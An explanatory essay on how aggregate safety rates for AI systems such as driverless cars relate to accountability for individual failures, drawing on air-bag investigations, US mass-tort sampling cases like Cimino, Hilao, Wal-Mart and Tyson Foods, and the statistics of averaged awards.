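# Aggregate safety statistics and accountability for individual AI failures

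## What is the difference between a safe record and an answer for one failure?

Developers and regulators usually state the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a rate, such as injury crashes per million miles for a driverless car or wrong decisions per thousand for software that screens benefit claims. Someone the system has hurt wants to know what happened in their case, who is responsible for it, and what they are owed. Even an excellent rate can leave those questions open. The debate over how far a statistic can replace an answer about an individual case is older than the AI industry. Much of it comes from American courts, which around 1990 faced more injury claims than they could try and considered deciding most of them from a sample.

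Suppose an old system harms 100 people in every million uses and its replacement harms 20. For simplicity, imagine the same million people under each system, with one use per person. The replacement harms 80 fewer people, but the 20 it harms may not all be among the 100 harmed by the old system. If *k* people would be harmed under both systems, the change spares 100 − *k* people and harms 20 − *k* people whom the old system would not have harmed. The net reduction is 80 for any value of *k*.

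| Harmed under either system (*k*) | Spared by the change | Newly harmed by the change | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Which row is true depends on why the systems fail. If both fail on the same hard cases, *k* will be near 20 and the change is close to a pure gain. If failures are random and independent, the expected overlap is 1,000,000 × 100/1,000,000 × 20/1,000,000, or 0.002 people. In that case, almost all of the 20 would have been fine under the old system.

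Nobody can calculate *k* from the record, because each person goes through only one of the two systems. Statisticians call the share of people whom a change makes worse off the *fraction negatively affected*, and *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that even experimental data can only bound this share, not determine it exactly. In the example, the bounds are zero and 20 per million. The paper adds that a change with an average effect of zero may still hurt a sizeable group. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) gives the example of a cancer treatment, which can improve survival through its therapeutic effect and harm patients through its side effects.

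Self-driving cars could reduce total deaths and still kill some people whom human drivers would not have killed. The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed this problem in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think* (2013), when traffic killed about 32,000 Americans a year. Halving that toll might mean saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. Lin doubted that anyone would readily accept cars that saved all 32,000 and killed 31,000 new people, although that would still be a net saving of 1,000 lives. But he also offered a defence of such trades. If today's victims are mostly victims of bad luck, there is no reason why it should be them, and replacing them with other unlucky people need not violate anyone's rights. Ryan Jenkins, another philosopher, is less troubled. In *Could Driverless Cars Harm People That Human Drivers Would Not?*, written for the American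 National Standards Institute, he pointed out that campaigns against drunk driving have presumably put some people into taxis that then crashed, and that nobody counts this against the campaigns. He judges a policy by the net number of deaths and injuries it prevents. Both men were discussing whether society should adopt the cars, and someone could agree entirely with Jenkins and still not know what a car's maker owes to one of the 4,000.

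### Rates, reviews and accountability

An *aggregate metric* summarises a system's performance over many uses, like the 20 harms per million above. It means little without a *benchmark*, the rate it is compared with, and the choice of benchmark can decide the result. Suppose the old system's 100 harms per million include those caused by drunk and exhausted operators, while careful operators cause only 15 per million. The new system, at 20, is then safer than the average operator but less safe than a careful one. The United Kingdom chose the stricter benchmark for self-driving vehicles. PACTS (2024), a British transport-safety council, reports that they must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

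The word "safe" allows for some harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which covers the regulation of automated driving, takes safety to mean freedom from *unreasonable* risk. A vehicle that took no risks would hardly move, so developers can reduce the risk to a tolerable level but cannot remove it. A regulator can therefore sincerely call the new system safe while knowing that it will harm about 20 people in the next million uses.

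*Individual review* is an inquiry into one event or decision to determine what happened, why, who is responsible and what they owe. Trials and appeals against refused benefits are both examples.

*Accountability* is a loose term, and the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. All of this happens after the conduct in question. By this definition, openness alone is not accountability, because a company can publish every crash it has had without any forum being entitled to question it. An explanation that cannot lead to consequences does not count either, since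 Bovens uses the possibility of consequences to distinguish accountability from providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone but are still good at getting people redress.

For somebody whom a machine has hurt, it helps to split those consequences in two, since paying the victim and mending the machine are different jobs and one can happen without the other. That gives accountability four parts:

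- **Explanation:** the responsible party gives an account of what happened and why.
- **Judgment:** somebody with authority to do so tests that account and decides whether the conduct was acceptable.
- **Repair:** the injured person receives compensation, a reversed decision or some other remedy.
- **Correction:** the responsible party changes whatever caused the failure.

A woman injured by the new system is one of the 20 counted in the maker's published rate of 20 per million. That rate may be accurate, and it may be an excellent reason to keep the system in use, but it doesn't explain what happened to her.

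### Four decisions that people run together

Arguments about AI safety often go wrong because the two sides are deciding different things. They may be deciding whether to deploy a system, whether its maker was at fault, whether a victim gets compensation, or what the engineers must fix. How much the system's failure rate matters depends on the decision.

Rates are most useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, because that decision looks forward, concerns a whole population, and is made before anyone knows who the victims will be. In 2017 a German ethics commission wrote that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving does, a well-known test now called *positive risk balance*. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, discuss the test in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle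 Safety* (2024) and consider it necessary but not sufficient. Single events can matter to deployment as well, because every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software, and a defect behind one crash may be present in all of them.

Fault depends much more on the event than on the overall record. Koopman and Widen define negligence as a failure to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken under the same circumstances, meaning the circumstances of the crash. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is negligent even after thirty years of safe driving. Statistics can still be evidence of fault, because a maker who knew that failures clustered in one situation and did nothing has a weaker defense than one who had no warning.

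An insurer or a public fund can compensate people without finding anyone at fault. The rate of harm helps set the budget. If the average loss in the example is $50,000, then 20 victims per million uses lose $1 million in total, and a charge of one dollar per use would cover their losses, leaving aside the cost of running the scheme. But before paying a claimant, somebody has to establish that the system harmed that person and how badly.

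To decide what to fix, engineers need counts to see whether failures are rising or clustering, and details of particular failures to find the mechanism. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates this work from deciding who is at fault. Section 61, which the official text marked as not yet in force, creates inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is "no part of that purpose". The Act also requires companies to provide what PACTS describes as event data, on incidents during self-driving, and exposure data, on miles driven. Both are needed to calculate an incident rate, while an inquiry into one crash starts from the event data.

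The air bag shows how much these decisions can differ for a single product. Air bags had saved an estimated 1,664 people by November 1996, according to *The Safety Problem*, an analysis by the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The inflating bags had also killed 31 children in relatively low-speed crashes, one adult passenger and 19 drivers. Overall, air bags had saved more than 30 people for each one they killed. The passenger-side record was much worse, with 164 saved and 32 killed. NHTSA called this a "serious dilemma" and kept the air bags.

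The remedy for air bag deaths came from investigating crashes one at a time. NHTSA's investigators confirmed the first death from an air bag in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. Their common finding, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010), was that the victim had been in the path of the opening bag. The victims included infants in rear-facing seats, short drivers sitting close to the wheel, and unbelted children thrown forward by hard braking. An overall count of lives saved would not have revealed this pattern. The National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026) recounts that NHTSA at first attributed the deaths to passengers not wearing belts, until documented deaths of belted children overturned that explanation. Bereaved parents pressed for blunter warning labels and largely got them. Campaigns moved children to the back seat, and manufacturers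 built bags that opened with less force and, later, bags that could sense a small passenger. Investigators confirmed a single death in 2008. By then the total since 1990 had passed 290, compared with NHTSA's gross estimate of 28,244 lives saved.

The rate supported deployment throughout, and the individual investigations showed what to change. Neither the 1,664 nor the 28,244 was enough to determine whether a given manufacturer had been careless or what it owed a given family.

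### Why the courts are a useful comparison

A *mass tort* is a civil wrong, such as selling a dangerous product, that injures many people. One familiar way to handle many claims together is the *class action*, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group with similar claims. Robert Bone, a law professor, explains its limits in *Statistical Adjudication* (1993). A class action for damages is supposed to decide only the questions that are identical for every member, such as whether the product was defective. Members rarely lose the same amount, so the lawsuit tends to split into separate ones when the court has to decide how much each person should be paid.

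In *statistical adjudication*, the court draws a *sample*, a small set of cases from the whole. Michael Saks and Peter Blanck explain in *Justice Improved* (1992) that every case in a random sample has an equal chance of selection. The court tries the sampled cases in full and then applies the result to cases that nobody has examined, which is called *extrapolation*. Bone gives an invented example with 50 people who have the same lung disease. Juries hear five of the cases and award $500,000, $250,000, $1.5 million, $750,000 and $500,000. The average is $700,000, and each of the other 45 people receives that sum without a trial. A settlement can also base its figures on earlier cases, but it needs the agreement of both sides, while a court could in principle impose sampling on people who object. Bone warns against overstating that difference, since someone facing years of delay may have little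 real choice about settling.

Perhaps the man awarded $1.5 million was far sicker than the woman awarded $250,000. Real differences between cases are called *heterogeneity*. Or perhaps they were equally sick and he got a generous jury. That would be *noise*, which is variation in judgments of the same case that comes from the judge, the jury or the circumstances. Saks and Blanck ask readers to think of any verdict as one draw from all the verdicts that the same case would produce if courts tried it repeatedly. We can't tell from the five figures alone how much of the spread is heterogeneity and how much is noise, and much of the legal argument depends on the answer.

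The courts' experience is useful because judges had to say which questions an average would decide and which people would go without a hearing, and the defendants' lawyers could object. Anyone who wants to use a system's overall record in place of an inquiry into its failures faces similar choices, but usually no one is there to challenge them.

The comparison is imperfect because courts sampled claims after the harm had occurred, to set payments, while companies and regulators mostly use AI metrics to justify deploying a system or keeping it in use. Courts also calculated their averages from full trials of people who said a product had injured them, then used those averages to set an award for each of the other claimants. An AI safety rate counts every use, including the 999,980 in the example that harmed nobody, and it can be computed without anyone examining the other 20 closely.

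## How have courts tried to decide thousands of claims from a sample?

American judges first tried statistical adjudication in Beaumont, Texas, where workers from the area's refineries, shipyards and chemical plants were suing makers of asbestos insulation. By autumn 1989, 3,031 of these cases were waiting before one federal judge, Robert Parker. For an earlier batch of about 900, he had planned to have a single jury decide the questions that every case shared, and then have small groups of plaintiffs prove their own injuries to other juries. He calculated that trying 3,000 cases in groups of ten would take up all of the court's trial time for three years. Jack Ratliff, a law professor Parker had appointed to advise him, reported that trying the cases one by one was no longer an option.

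### The Texas asbestos cases

Parker's first plan kept the single jury for the shared questions, such as which products were defective and when each company should have known of the danger. The same jury would then hear the full cases of 11 class representatives and any evidence the lawyers wanted to offer about 30 other plaintiffs, 15 picked by each side. Experts would use questionnaires and 45-minute interviews under oath to tell the jury how the remaining 2,990 plaintiffs compared with these 41. The jury would estimate what percentage of the class each company's products had reached and award a lump sum for each disease, which the judge would later divide among the plaintiffs. The sample was not random because the lawyers would choose most of it.

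The companies asked the regional appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to stop the plan before the trial began. The plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that some of their clients would get more than they would have won alone and others less. But they argued that this was a problem only for the plaintiffs, since the companies would pay what they owed as long as the total was about right.

Judge Patrick Higginbotham rejected that argument in *In re Fibreboard Corporation* (1990). Texas law required a plaintiff to prove that a company's own product had caused his disease. Experts who compared 2,990 people with 41 could show at best that the company's asbestos was the cause in most cases. Higginbotham thought that accepting this as proof would change what manufacturers owed, even if it was "dressed as a change in procedure", and that a federal court had no power to rewrite Texas law. He wrote of the proposed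 proceeding, "It is called a trial, but it is not." He found the arguments for a shortcut compelling but told the plaintiffs to take them to Congress and the state legislature. He allowed Parker to go ahead with the shared questions.

Parker first went back to the idea of small groups, but changed his mind some months later. Settlements and dismissals eventually cut the cases to 2,298, and even then, trying one group of ten a week would have taken about four and a half years. His second plan, which Judge William Garwood described in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries* (1998), used a random sample.

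One jury spent about eight weeks on the shared questions and on the full cases of ten class representatives. Two other juries then spent about twelve weeks deciding whether each person in 160 other cases had an asbestos-related disease and how much money would compensate for it. The court had drawn those cases at random from five disease groups. Under the plan, each of the other 2,128 plaintiffs would receive the average award for their disease without a trial.

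| Disease | Claims | Claims sampled | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

The averages include 12 cases in which the jury awarded nothing and 35 in which the judge reduced the award. Individual awards varied widely, from $200,000 to more than $2 million for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills quickly, and from under $100,000 to more than $1 million for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

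The strangest figure is the average award for pleural disease, which was higher than the average for lung cancer. Pleural disease affects the membrane around the lungs, and its more common form usually causes no disability. Patrick Hazel, a law professor who testified for the plaintiffs, could not explain the high average and was also struck by how much the two juries' verdicts differed. The juries may have been inconsistent, or the sampled pleural cases may have been unusually severe. The explanation mattered because more than 900 untried plaintiffs had pleural disease. If the average was even $10,000 too high, the companies would overpay by about $9 million.

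The court held a one-day hearing on whether the 160 cases were representative. A statistician had compared them with the untried cases on 12 characteristics, including age, smoking and years of exposure, and found a close match in each disease group. His comparison did not cover pain, lost wages or medical bills, and he had not looked at the verdicts. Clerks in the plaintiffs' law offices had supplied his data, and when a lawyer asked him what "total years of exposure" meant, he said he would be guessing. A random draw gives some protection against an unrepresentative sample, whatever anyone measures afterwards, but nobody at the hearing testified that the sampled plaintiffs had losses similar to those of the other 2,128.

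The plan's worst weakness was that no jury decided which companies had made which workers ill. Parker had meant to have a jury decide, for each of 22 worksites, more than 50 trades and four decades, whether workers had been around enough asbestos to get sick and what share of the blame each company deserved. Partway through the sample trials, the parties agreed to skip this stage. Pittsburgh Corning, the main company left in the case, accepted a ten percent share of the blame for calculating judgments, but reserved its right to argue that the whole plan was unlawful. It admitted only that some workers in each trade had breathed enough asbestos to cause asbestosis, and that one of its products had been present at the sites from 1962 to 1982. The judge told the two juries in the sample trials to assume that every plaintiff had had enough exposure.

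That assumption mattered a great deal, because in an ordinary Texas case a plaintiff had to show that he worked often, regularly and close to a particular company's product just to get his case before a jury. Pittsburgh Corning had offered evidence that a typical refinery covers several square miles, that exposure varied within a single trade, and that only a fairly small percentage of heavily exposed people develop asbestosis.

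Garwood and his colleagues reversed the judgments in 1998, about eight years after Parker had devised the plan. Garwood accepted that the juries in the sampled cases had properly assessed each person's losses, but no jury had found that Pittsburgh Corning's asbestos caused anyone's disease. In the untried cases, no jury had decided either question for each person. Texas law required proof about "individuals, not groups", and the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution gave the company a right to have a jury decide those facts. Parker could therefore have saved the 160 sample verdicts by letting the juries hear evidence about exposure, but the 2,128 awards based on them would still have failed. By 1998 the courts had entered judgments against Pittsburgh Corning for about $69 million in 157 cases, and pending orders would have cost it roughly another $1.3 billion. The court's objection did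 not apply to nine of the 157 judgments, which came from the class representatives' full trials.

Michael Abramowicz, a law professor, recounts in *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025) that a committee of federal judges, including Parker, asked Congress in 1991 to create a national body to handle asbestos claims and to authorise sampling. Judge Thomas Hogan, another member, dissented on sampling, which he called "novel and radical". Congress did not act on either proposal.

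### The victims of the Marcos regime

In 1996, two years before the reversal in *Cimino*, another appeals court approved the use of a sample. *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* concerned people whom the regime of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, had tortured, killed or made to disappear. Victims and their families filed 10,059 claims. The trial judge threw out 518 as invalid on their face, and a statistician drew 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random.

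A special master, an official whom a judge appoints to help with a case, then took sworn testimony from the sampled claimants in the Philippines. He decided which claims were valid, valued each one, and recommended awards for the whole class. Abramowicz explains that the master and the statistician testified to a jury, which also received testimony from the sampled claimants. The jurors disagreed with the master about some of the 137 sampled claims but followed his recommendations for the rest. In *Cimino*, by contrast, the jurors assessed only the plaintiffs whose cases they heard, and the judge calculated the averages afterwards.

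The master also had to allow for false or mistaken claims among the thousands that nobody had examined. As Justice Antonin Scalia described the method in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the sample supplied both the validity and the value of the untested claims. The arithmetic is simple:

total award = number of claims × share of sampled claims that are valid × average value of a valid claim

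Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 claims and the master examines 100. He finds 95 valid, with an average value of $50,000. The total award is then 1,000 × 0.95 × $50,000, or $47.5 million, which is $2.5 million less than if the defendant paid every claim as valid. But the master has identified only five invalid claims. If the other 900 are like the sample, about 45 of them are also invalid, and nobody knows which. A discount can protect the defendant from overpaying in total while some of the money still goes to people who are owed nothing. If the court divides the rest of the award equally among the untested claimants, each one with a valid claim gets $47,500 instead of $50,000.

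The size of the sample was also in dispute. Judge Pamela Rymer, dissenting in *Hilao v. Estate of Ferdinand Marcos*, wrote that the plaintiffs' statistician would have wanted 384 claims to generalise to all 10,059 within five percentage points. That number comes from a standard formula for estimating a share *p* with 95 percent confidence:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05²

If half of the claims might be invalid, *p* is 0.5 and the required sample size, *n*, is 384. If about nine in ten are valid, *n* falls to 138, close to the 137 claims sampled. So 137 was a reasonable number for someone who already expected most claims to be valid. Neither figure measures how precisely the sample estimated the average *value* of a claim, because that precision depends on how much the values varied.

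Rymer had a more basic objection. She did not think that reviewing transcripts from a selected group of victims satisfied due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The statistician had built his database from claim forms that assumed the claimant had been tortured, and the master was using statistics to decide whether the regime had caused people's injuries as well as what those injuries were worth. There was also a problem with the sample itself, because the master replaced any claimant he could not reach with another. Abramowicz points out that this meant extrapolating from people who could cooperate to people who perhaps could not, and that it would have been more cautious to count a missing claimant as having recovered nothing.

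The majority thought separate trials for more than 9,000 people would be worse than sampling. They held that such trials would be impossible, and wasteful because the injuries were so similar. They weighed both sides' interests under the Supreme Court's usual balancing test for due process and concluded that the victims' need for a workable procedure favoured using the sample.

The courts in *Hilao* and *Cimino* were applying different law, so their decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Marcos claims arose under federal and international law, so no state's definition of causation applied, and the estate had not claimed a Seventh Amendment right to a jury. Garwood pointed to both differences in *Cimino*, but he also made clear that he agreed with Rymer.

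### Test trials

In a *bellwether trial*, the court tries a few sample cases in full, and the verdicts bind only the people in those cases. Lawyers in the remaining cases can use the results to negotiate.

The verdicts help the two sides settle the remaining claims by giving both an estimate of what a typical claim is worth. Suppose a court tries ten typical cases and the plaintiffs win four, with an average award of $500,000. The average over all ten is $200,000. If another trial would cost each side $50,000, the next plaintiff can expect to come away with about $150,000 and the defendant can expect to spend about $250,000. Both do better with any settlement between those amounts. Before the test trials, the plaintiff's lawyer might have expected an award of $600,000 and the defendant's lawyer $20,000, so no settlement would have been acceptable to both. A plaintiff who thinks her case is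 much stronger than the ten can still turn down the offer and ask for her own trial.

Sampling works only if the tested cases resemble the others. *In re Chevron U.S.A.* (1997) concerned pollution from an old oil-storage pit. Roughly 3,000 neighbours were suing, and the trial judge told each side to choose 15 plaintiffs for a first trial. Each side's lawyers would naturally pick the cases that best suited them, so the court might have learned about 15 very strong claims and 15 very weak ones but little about the thousands in between. Chevron complained that the trial was meant to produce verdicts for use as benchmarks in settling the remaining claims. The Fifth Circuit held that a bellwether trial needs representative cases and that nobody had shown these 30 to be representative. It barred the judge from using their results for any purpose affecting the untried claims.

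The majority in *Chevron* also wrote favourably about using representative test verdicts, but Garwood rejected this as support for the plaintiffs' averages in *Cimino*. The *Chevron* plan had left each remaining plaintiff's causation and losses for later trials and used the test verdicts to encourage settlement, so the court had never approved using such verdicts to *decide* anyone else's claim.

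Settlements can be as rough as the averages that judges have rejected. Hazel, the law professor in *Cimino*, had read the defence lawyers' memos about possible settlements. The lawyers noted the type of disease, smoking in the lung cancer cases, whether the plaintiff was over 60 or 65, and apparently whether the disease affected the plaintiff's ability to work. Apart from smoking, Hazel saw no sign that they had considered any plaintiff's individual characteristics. So even without Parker's plan, a man with asbestosis might well have settled for a sum taken from a table.

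### "Trial by Formula"

The Supreme Court first ruled on this kind of sampling in 2011, in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. Three women had sued Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees, alleging that its local managers favoured men in pay and promotion. The company had about 3,400 stores and left most of these decisions to the managers' discretion. The women wanted a court order to stop the discrimination, as well as back pay.

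The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that had approved the Marcos sample, thought the trial judge could handle the back pay in much the same way. A master would examine a random sample of the women's claims, and the court would use the results to determine the number and value of the valid claims in the rest of the class.

All nine justices rejected this approach, which Scalia called "Trial by Formula". If a woman claimed back pay, Wal-Mart was entitled to argue that it had paid her less, or passed her over, for a lawful reason. The Rules Enabling Act forbids courts from using procedural rules, including those for class actions, to "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". A class action therefore could not take away the company's chance to defend each decision. This reasoning resembles Higginbotham's objection in *Fibreboard*, except that here the underlying right came from federal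 law.

The justices split five to four on a separate question, whether the women's claims had enough in common to form a class. Scalia wrote for the majority that the women were challenging millions of employment decisions and needed some "glue" to hold together the reasons for them. The women offered statistics on pay and promotion, about 120 individual accounts, and the opinion of a sociologist who believed that Wal-Mart's culture left it open to bias. But the sociologist could not estimate what share of decisions reflected stereotypes, and one manager's reason for passing over a woman was little evidence of why a manager elsewhere had done so.

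Abramowicz notes that the Court discussed sampling in about half a page at the end of a long opinion and explained its reasoning in only one sentence. That is little support for a rule with such wide effects. Many ordinary rulings on procedure and evidence also change what a plaintiff recovers, and Scalia did not explain why sampling goes further than they do.

### The time study at Tyson Foods

Five years later, the Court upheld a verdict that relied on an average. The workers in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) slaughtered and cut up hogs at a plant in Storm Lake, Iowa. They said Tyson owed them overtime for the minutes they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had paid some of them for a few minutes a day and others for none, and it had never recorded how long putting on and taking off the gear took.

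Justice Anthony Kennedy, in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo*, described how the workers filled the gap. Their expert, Kenneth Mericle, made 744 video observations of people changing. He averaged the times and estimated that changing took 18 minutes a day in the cutting and trimming departments and 21.25 minutes in the department where the hogs were killed. A second expert, Liesl Fox, combined these averages with each worker's own records:

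hours worked = recorded hours + average changing time − changing time already paid

Kennedy gives the example of someone in the kill department who has 39.125 recorded hours in a six-day week and was paid for one hour of changing time. Adding the average changing time of 21.25 minutes a day, or 2.125 hours a week, and subtracting the hour already paid gives 40.25 hours, so Tyson owes a quarter of an hour of overtime. A colleague with 38 recorded hours and the same paid hour would total 39.125 and be owed nothing. By this method, 212 of the 3,344 workers had no claim. Fox's calculations supported an award of about $6.7 million for the others, and the jury awarded about $2.9 million.

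Kennedy reasoned that the workers could use the study together if each of them could have relied on it when suing alone. He thought each could, because the study would probably have been necessary in all 3,344 separate lawsuits. The Court had held in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946) that an employer that fails to keep required records cannot defeat its workers' claims by pointing to the missing records. Tyson could still argue that the study was inaccurate, and that defence would be the same against every worker. In Kennedy's view, the women at Wal-Mart failed this test because a woman suing alone could not have won by describing how other managers had treated other women. The Storm Lake workers, by contrast, had the same workplace, similar jobs and the same pay policy.

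Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), argued that the workers failed Kennedy's own test. Mericle had observed about 53 people for each activity, and no two took the same time. In the cutting and trimming departments, putting on gear at the lockers before a shift took from 0.583 minutes to more than 10. The study's average for this activity in the kill department was 6.4 minutes, but Donald Brown, who worked there, testified that it took him around two. Thomas asked how Brown could have won an individual lawsuit with a figure his own testimony contradicted.

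Small errors could also change who had a claim. Kennedy's worker with 39.125 recorded hours reaches 40 hours only if changing takes at least 18.75 minutes a day, so he is owed nothing if the true time is 18 minutes instead of 21.25. According to Thomas, Fox's evidence showed that another 282 workers would lose their claims if the averages were even slightly too high, and a further 110 would if the true figure was 15 minutes.

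Thomas saw the reduced award as a sign that the jury had not believed Mericle's averages. He may have been right, but the jurors had also decided that Tyson did not have to pay for changing during meal breaks, which would have lowered the total anyway. They awarded a single sum without saying how many minutes a day they accepted. No worker had received any of the money when the case reached the Supreme Court, and the justices left the lower courts to decide how to divide it.

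Thomas is right about Brown, and Kennedy's main answer was that juries should generally decide how persuasive a study is. The decision is easier to defend for workers who had no measurement of their own. The average supplied one number that Tyson had not recorded, and the rest of the calculation used each worker's own hours and pay. In *Cimino*, by contrast, the average replaced the whole inquiry into what a person had lost.

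### The law since *Tyson Foods*

Abramowicz concluded in 2025 that statistical adjudication in class actions was "seemingly dead". Lawyers may use a random sample as *evidence* about every class member if it would also help prove each member's individual claim. But courts will not try a random sample of *cases* and use the results to enter judgment for everyone else.

Lower courts have often read the *Tyson Foods* exception narrowly. In 2016, a federal court in California found that evidence about unpaid work at the car-parts chain AutoZone was more like the evidence in *Wal-Mart*, even though the workers, like those in *Tyson Foods*, were trying to prove how much time they had spent. In 2021, a court in Georgia refused to let drivers sue the insurer State Farm as a class over its formula for the value that cars lose after damage, because without the formula someone would have to work out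 the loss for each car. A New York court held in 2023 that averaging class members' different interest rates would be trial by formula. But in the same year, another California court accepted representative evidence from workers at Leprino Foods. Abramowicz says that courts accepting such evidence have stressed that the plaintiffs all received the same treatment, so nobody needed a formula to assign them different amounts.

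Scholars disagree about how far courts can still rely on sampling. One hard case is a variation on *Tyson Foods* in which security cameras had filmed every worker changing every day, and the court must decide whether it can watch a random sample of the videos and apply the average to everyone. Jonah Gelbach, a law professor, reads the decision as being about evidence that fills a gap, and he thinks an average is generally no longer useful once there is direct evidence about the person. Bone would also allow sampling to overcome other serious obstacles to proof, depending on the purpose of the law and how much the cases differ, so on his reading the court could probably use the sample. Abramowicz thinks both scholars read the justices' words sensibly but are too hopeful about what the justices would do. He suspects the justices really object to entering judgment without giving each side a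 chance to present evidence about the individual, but he admits that this is speculative, since the Court did not rule on due process in either *Wal-Mart* or *Tyson Foods*.

If he is right, a larger sample or a better statistical model would not satisfy the Court, but legislation might. Abramowicz thinks the justices could well uphold a sampling scheme that Congress had created, particularly one run by an administrative agency. The federal office that hears Medicare appeals has already experimented with statistical sampling.

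## When is an average more accurate than a separate verdict?

People arguing over Judge Parker's asbestos plan mostly treated an averaged award as a cheap substitute for a verdict. Saks and Blanck, whose 1992 article Abramowicz calls the first sustained academic proposal for statistical adjudication, went further and argued that a properly calculated average would be more accurate than a verdict.

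Saks and Blanck's argument depends on their definition of the "true" award as the average of all the verdicts the same case could produce. They see any one verdict as a single draw from that set. Suppose a court has 1,000 identical cases and tries 100 of them. This is equivalent to trying one case 100 times, so the average of the 100 verdicts should be close to the true award, and most of the separate verdicts will be further away. By this reasoning, the court should give all 1,000 plaintiffs the average, including the 100 who had their own trials.

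Awards for the same case can vary widely. In one experiment, mock jurors all judged the same antitrust case, and their awards averaged $193,088 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $181,951. With that much spread, about a third of jurors would award less than $11,000 or more than $375,000. If the awards were averaged in batches of 49, about two thirds of the batch averages would fall between $167,095 and $219,081. These figures are for individual jurors, and a jury's verdict presumably varies less. If twelve jurors simply averaged their awards, the standard deviation would drop to about $53,000.

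*When 10 Trials are Better than 1000*, by the law professor Edward Cheng (2012), took up the same idea and added two more reasons a few trials might be more accurate than many, which Allan Erbsen explains in a 2013 review for Jotwell. First, a jury that hears several cases, rather than just one, can calibrate each award against the others, which should make extreme verdicts less common. Second, Cheng argued that courts can make use of the tendency of each side's lawyers to pick their best cases. If the claims follow a bell curve, the strongest and weakest are equally far from the middle, so a court can find the average from very few trials.

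The last idea is the weakest. Suppose most claims are worth $50,000 and a few are worth $1 million. The midpoint between the extremes is $525,000, more than ten times the typical claim. Saks and Blanck themselves describe awards on a typical court's docket as bunched at the low end, with a long tail of large ones. Cheng claimed only that sampling can be more accurate than separate verdicts "under the right conditions". For a simple average, those conditions follow from a little algebra.

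### The condition

Suppose each verdict equals the case's true value plus noise that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *s* dollars. True values differ from case to case with a standard deviation of *t* dollars. The court tries *n* randomly chosen cases and awards the average verdict to someone whose case it has not tried.

If that person had a trial, the only error would be the noise, so the expected squared error would be *s*².

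The average can miss for two reasons. This person's true loss may differ from the group's, which contributes *t*². The sample may also misjudge the group, because of the cases it happened to include and the juries that happened to hear them. A single verdict drawn at random has variance *t*² + *s*², and averaging *n* of them divides this by *n*. The expected squared error is therefore

*t*² + (*t*² + *s*²)/*n*

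Bavli and Chen (2017), in *Shrinkage Estimation in the Adjudication of Civil Damage Claims*, use the same expression for untried claims. The average is more accurate than a trial when this is less than *s*². Multiplying through by *n* and collecting terms gives *t*²(*n* + 1) < *s*²(*n* − 1), or

*t*² < *s*² × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

With a large sample, the average is more accurate than a separate verdict whenever the real differences between cases are smaller than the random error in judging them.

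If *s* = $100,000 and there are 50 trials, the average is more accurate than a separate verdict when *t* is below about $98,000. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for an untried person.

| Spread of true losses (*t*) | Own trial | Average of 10 trials | Average of 50 trials | Average of 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $32,000 | $14,000 | $3,000 |
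| $50,000 | $100,000 | $61,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 |
| $150,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 | $152,000 | $150,000 |

In the middle row, ten trials leave everyone else with a typical error of $61,000, compared with $100,000 if the court tried every case, which supports Cheng's title. In the bottom row, the average is less accurate than a trial however many cases the court samples, because the typical person is $150,000 from the group's average and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

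There is even such a thing as too many trials. If the people in the sample keep their own verdicts, as they did in *Cimino*, each extra trial replaces an average with a noisier award. Bavli and Chen report that, for a class of *N* claims, the sample that minimises the total squared error is

*n* = √[*N* × (*s*² + *t*²)/(*s*² − *t*²)]

For 1,000 claims with *s* = $100,000 and *t* = $50,000, the court should try about 41 cases. If *t* is at least as large as *s*, the court should try every case.

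Sampling can make individual awards more accurate but the total less accurate, and the defendant cares about the total. With 1,000 claims and the same *s* and *t*, trying every case gives a typical error of about $3 million in the total, because high and low verdicts largely cancel. Trying 50 gives a typical error of about $16 million, because each sampled verdict counts roughly 20 times. Saks and Blanck, like the plaintiffs' lawyers in Texas, thought the defendant had little to complain about. They expected the errors to cancel, as they would for an employer whose payroll computer added random amounts to some paychecks and subtracted them from others. That is right on average, but it overlooks how much the total can vary.

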